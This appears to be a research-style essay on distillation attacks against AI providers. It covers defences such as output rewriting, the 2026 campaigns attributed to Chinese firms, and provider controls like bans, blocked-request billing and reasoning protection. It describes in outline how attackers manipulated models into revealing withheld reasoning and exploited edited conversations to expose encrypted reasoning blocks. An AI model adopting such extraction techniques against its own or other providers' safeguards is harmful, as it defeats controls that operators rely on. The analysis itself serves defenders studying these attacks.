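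An inspection of their public data suggests why the defence looked so strong. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting had cut the median GSM8K answer from 240 words to two, and that 72% of the rewritten answers had five words or fewer. If the reported students trained on similar data, this version of the defence mostly removed the working, much as Jiang had done. An attacker can't recover the reasoning by paraphrasing a two-word answer, and asking again would probably return the same two words. The teacher's score counts only the final result, so it doesn't reflect the loss to a customer who wanted an explanation.

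### Which attackers has nobody tested?

Libon and colleagues kept D at 5,231 throughout, although they could have tested a smaller value by dropping some of the problems. An attacker with 500 problems and 20,000 calls would have been a useful comparison, because it would have depended much more on repeated answers.

They also didn't test an attacker whose Q is smaller than D. Cleaning should still help such an attacker, since it works on each answer separately, but the choice of prompts might matter more than retries.

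The evidence also comes from small models and mostly from maths. The teacher that Libon and colleagues attacked had 7 billion parameters, and the problems came with answers that made retries easy to judge. A larger teacher might be more certain of its words and so harder to disrupt. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared extraction attacks and also found mixed results for defences that alter outputs, so success against one attack is weak evidence of success against others.

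### What can a defender reply?

A defender can try to make the damage harder to find. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method that alters sentences in which the model backtracks or changes course, and avoids the random tokens common in antidistillation sampling. Altering randomly chosen sentences instead harmed the student much less. An attacker that only removes visible nonsense would probably recover less from these answers. But Libon and colleagues list this work among the evaluations that send each prompt once, so it's unclear how well the method would work against an attacker that sends the same prompt repeatedly.

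A provider could also make exact retries useless by returning a stored answer to every repeated prompt, but then honest users couldn't replace a bad answer by resending the same prompt either.

Javaheri and colleagues recommend examining groups of related queries, much as the detectors described earlier examine batches of prompts. This would directly limit Q, but the provider has to link the queries during the attack.

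A defence may also be worth having if it only makes copying more expensive. If an attacker needs twice as many calls, that part of the bill doubles and the provider has more chances to notice. Antidistillation sampling does poorly by this standard. At the weaker strengths, an attacker with 5,231 prompts could nearly undo it with about 5,000 extra calls, while the provider would take almost three times as long to generate each answer for all its customers.

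## What limits the attackers seen in practice?

Since early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the US government have accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. By their accounts, the largest campaigns used far more calls than any of the language-model experiments described so far, and many of the prompts came from the accused companies' own customers. The attackers put much of their effort into obtaining reasoning that the providers try to hide.

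### The disclosed campaigns

In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google issued a similar warning at about the same time. Later that month, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each exchange is a request and its answer, equivalent to one call. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies used proxy services that resell it.

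The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

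Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company.

Not all of these exchanges became training examples. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic also counted 3 million exchanges from Zhipu over ten days in June, and Zhipu used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected.

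Also in September, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (NSA, CISA, and FBI, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

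OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published at the end of that month, describes a campaign, first seen in early July, to obtain the internal reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations.

### How good is the evidence?

Only the providers can see the traffic, so outsiders must take most of this on trust. Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors. It says some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI attributed parts of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass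 used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence. Both companies also have a stake in these claims. Anthropic, for example, presents the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China.

The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have mixed in later activity. They also write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time. Anthropic's own September report mentions only one distillation case involving its top models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

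Two competing companies and three agencies describe much the same behaviour, so the general account of the campaigns is credible. The exact volumes and the attributions are less certain.

### How much does distillation explain?

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers make a lasting gain from each American model they distil, at a time when AI is starting to speed up AI research.

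Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the February campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The research model Olmo 3 had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and a set ten times larger would have been reasonable. The campaigns therefore collected enough data to improve a model noticeably. But it is difficult to integrate another model's answers into a training programme, and researchers have often found that training on them unexpectedly made their own model worse.

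The same estimate gives only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. That could have helped with a particular skill, but it seems unlikely to have been the core of a frontier model. DeepSeek's traffic in July was about 80 times larger, so its dependence on Claude may have grown, though some of those calls served DeepSeek's customers.

The volumes show how much data a company took, not how much its models improved, so they can't settle the argument. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the harvested data. The accused companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the result also depends on how much computing power is available to train the student model.

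### How do the volumes compare with research budgets?

Jiang's attacker and the largest attacks that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested used 10,000 calls. Libon and colleagues gave their attacker at most 20,924. Alibaba made about 140 times that many on its busiest day and over 7,000 times that many in three months. Only the smaller campaigns are on a scale that researchers have studied. Wu and colleagues generated 1.6 million programming solutions, more than Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges or DeepSeek's first 150,000.

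Some of the difference comes from the type of task. A coding agent reads files, issues commands and looks at the results, and each step can be a separate exchange. If an average task took 100 exchanges, to use an invented figure, MiniMax's 13 million would cover 130,000 tasks, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of D. The experiments mostly used single questions with single answers, so their results may not apply to agents.

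The attackers may also have made more calls than they needed. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could produce significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The companies may have wanted the last few points of performance, or their calls may have been so cheap that waste didn't matter.

Volumes are also high because the answers go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. It could presumably move so quickly because it already had the prompts. Each call uses up some of Q, but an attacker can send the same D prompts to every new teacher.

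### Where did the prompts come from?

An attacker with a popular product has a steady supply of realistic prompts. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. Xiaomi saved its users' coding sessions and replayed them. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its models partly to collect such sessions, since most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending.

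These are about the best prompts a distiller could have, because they come from the student model's future users. Shafran and colleagues found that in-distribution inputs mattered most when copying classifiers, and the companies behaved as if the same were true of copying agents.

Buying transcripts is even simpler, because a company that buys another user's conversation with Claude gets both the prompt and the answer without querying the model itself. Some proxy services save and sell their customers' exchanges, so the same market supplies both model access and prompts. Purchased transcripts don't fit the (Q, D, P) scheme very well, because they are finished training examples that use up neither the buyer's query budget nor its stock of unanswered prompts.

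The attackers still work to get certain kinds of prompts. Anthropic noted in February that one purpose of the campaigns was to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task needs a way to check the answer, and a coding task also needs files and software to work on. User conversations rarely include either. Zhipu built security challenges from public collections of software vulnerabilities and used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the programming environments behind its users' sessions.

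So these companies probably had plenty of everyday prompts and too few difficult tasks with reliable checks. This fits Libon and colleagues' view that good prompts are costly, but it isn't strong evidence for it. A company might ask Claude to write tasks because its own staff can't write enough, or only because Claude is cheaper.

### Why ask for grades?

DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers against written criteria. In reinforcement learning, the student model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader's prompt contains the student's latest attempt, so every attempt gives the attacker a new prompt to send.

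If an attacker has 10,000 tasks and the student makes eight attempts at each, grading them takes 80,000 calls. After a round of training, the student writes different answers, so the attacker can make another 80,000 calls on the same tasks. A data-limited attacker can use many calls this way without getting repeated answers. This method also needs no reference solutions, which helps with essays or advice, where a majority vote among answers doesn't work.

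The teacher's judgement limits the student. If Claude rates long answers higher, the student will learn to write long answers, however many calls the attacker makes. The student is also trained only on the tasks the attacker has.

### Why go after the reasoning?

The disclosures describe more effort to obtain reasoning traces than any other kind of output. According to Anthropic, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all built systems to collect these traces. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and most failed. It then used the successful techniques in a larger attack.

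A company with millions of calls can use a few thousand to find out what information it can get from the interface. Once it finds a technique that works, every later call is more useful. If Q or D were the tightest limit, the company would do better to buy more accounts or write more tasks than to look for such techniques.

OpenAI trained students from the same base model on either exact traces from an Astra-level teacher or the summaries and final answers that users can see. The students trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests and kept their advantage after a small amount of reinforcement learning, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings.

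Javaheri and colleagues concluded instead that an attacker who continues with reinforcement learning can get equivalent gains in reasoning from what current interfaces already return. The two results may differ because OpenAI tested security work and used only light reinforcement learning. If the Javaheri result holds for large students, hiding the exact traces makes copying more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

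### What does each control restrict?

Providers have responded with controls on accounts, on requests and on what the interface returns.

| Control | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Rate limits | Lower Q for each account |
| Identity checks | Lower Q by making accounts harder to get |
| Bans | Lower Q by shortening the life of accounts |
| Charges for blocked requests | Lower Q for a given amount of money |
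| Traffic classifiers | Lower Q, and make some prompts unusable |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Changes P, so each answer teaches less |
| Checks on edited conversations | Change P, so hidden reasoning is harder to recover |

A rate limit applies to one account, but the attackers used thousands. Their daily budget is

calls per day = number of accounts × calls per account per day.

At its peak, Alibaba made about 860 calls a day from each of roughly 3,500 accounts. During one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day from each. An ordinary customer can easily make six calls in a day, so no reasonable rate limit would have stopped Moonshot.

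Bans and identity checks work on the number of accounts. If an account costs a fixed amount to set up, its cost per call is

price of an account / (calls per day × days before the ban).

Spreading traffic thinly across accounts makes an attack harder to notice but much more expensive per call. Suppose an account costs $5, an invented figure. If it makes 860 calls a day and is banned after one day, it adds about 0.6 cents to the cost of each call. If it makes six calls a day and is banned after ten days, it adds about 8 cents. Attackers can avoid this increase if the accounts also carry other customers' traffic. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

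Replacing accounts seems to have been easy. Just Security reports that attackers replaced banned accounts within hours. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together. OpenAI also closes whole networks, and according to 新智元 it bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week. Ban counts reflect the provider's effort, but nobody can tell whether Q is falling without knowing how many new accounts the attackers open.

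Restricting access has worked better so far. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. LawAI argues that governments should act against illegitimate access to models rather than distillation itself.

#### Charging for failure

In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for the input when a classifier blocked a request before the model had produced any output (Bricken, Murag and Grace, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, 2026). By October, a customer could pay for a blocked request without getting an answer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

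The change affects attackers much more than ordinary customers. If a classifier blocks a share b of requests and the sender pays for all of them, one answer costs

price of input / (1 − b) + price of output.

Suppose the input to a request costs 1 cent and the output 4 cents. If blocked requests are free, each answer costs 5 cents. If the provider charges for the input of blocked requests, an attacker who has 90% of its requests blocked pays 14 cents per answer, and one with 99% blocked pays $1.04. A customer with 0.1% blocked still pays almost exactly 5 cents.

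The charges do little to stop an attacker from testing the defences, since 12,000 blocked requests would cost $120 at these prices. They matter less to someone using stolen payment cards or access keys, as Anthropic says the proxy services often do, because the victim gets the bill.

#### Protecting the reasoning

Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which a developer sends back with the next request so that the model can continue that reasoning. Attackers found that they could get the model to reveal the blocks' contents by changing the surrounding conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the response, a check in the interface that returns an error if the earlier conversation has changed. The check at first applied only to accounts opened from 31 August 2026, but for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts.

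On several models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can now use the block. This makes a ban more damaging to attackers, who can't easily move their collected transcripts to a new account and extract the reasoning there.

OpenAI made similar changes. Its interface discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and classifiers check the model's instructions to other software for leaked reasoning. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker would need an average of about two calls per trace from the older model and 500 from the newer one.

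That calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to work, but real attackers learn from their successes. At a rate of 0.2%, an attacker who tried 12,000 techniques once each would still find about 24 that worked. If one of them worked reliably, the attacker could use it until the provider noticed. An average success rate is therefore a worse measure of security than how quickly the provider can find and block the best remaining technique.

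### Does any control reach the data budget?

A provider can't take away prompts that an attacker already holds, and after a ban the attacker can reuse them with another account or another teacher. The closest a provider can come is to block a whole subject with a classifier, which reduces D only until a comparable teacher without such a block is available. Zhipu initially tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills, but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards in that area degraded the results. Its security prompts had become nearly useless with Fable, but Zhipu still had them, and its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

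A provider might also refuse requests to write large numbers of training tasks. That would remove one source of prompts, but an attacker can have an open model write them instead, perhaps less well.

Protecting the users whose conversations become prompts may be the most direct way to reduce D. The sessions the companies sent to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data, and in one case login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic thinks the practice probably conflicts with privacy laws and the companies' own terms of service. If regulators or customers stopped it, the companies would lose some of their best prompts, and so would anyone who buys transcripts from proxy services. Model providers can report the practice, but they can't enforce those laws.

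### Did the new defences work?

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This figure appears to refer to reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that distillers harvested 10 to 100 times fewer of these tokens than before.

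If the fall applied equally to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave the equivalent of about 15 million and a 99% cut about 1.5 million. Either would still exceed the query budgets used in most research. An attacker that loses access to the reasoning may also keep collecting final answers and summaries, which a count of reasoning tokens would miss.

Anthropic calls its evidence early, and it can measure only the distillation it detects, so a company that found a less visible method would appear to have stopped. Some of the traffic may also have moved to other providers, as Zhipu's did. The reported fall is large enough that the measures very likely made extraction harder, but the evidence would be more convincing if the next generation of suspected copies turned out to be weaker.

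### What do honest users pay?

Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to Radar Digital. That hardly matters to someone who sends a few requests a day. But if the rate were exactly 0.1% per request and the errors were independent, an agent making 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block. Real errors probably fall mostly on a few kinds of work, so most developers would see none and a few would see them often.

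Preserved thinking also creates work for developers whose programs edit earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it or change the tools available to the model. They can instead let the interface drop the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens and recommends it only as a temporary fix. Keeping conversations unchanged saves time and money because the interface can reuse more of its earlier processing.

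O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that something is going wrong, and someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage. A summary may preserve some of that warning, but the customer has to trust that the provider didn't leave out the important part.

The NSA, CISA, and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, which customers would find harder to detect. Altered output has the weaknesses that Libon and colleagues found, and a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew hidden safeguards on Fable 5 that had restricted work on developing frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes the company's apology, in which it said that invisible safeguards had let it release the model quickly with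 very few false positives, but called that "the wrong tradeoff".
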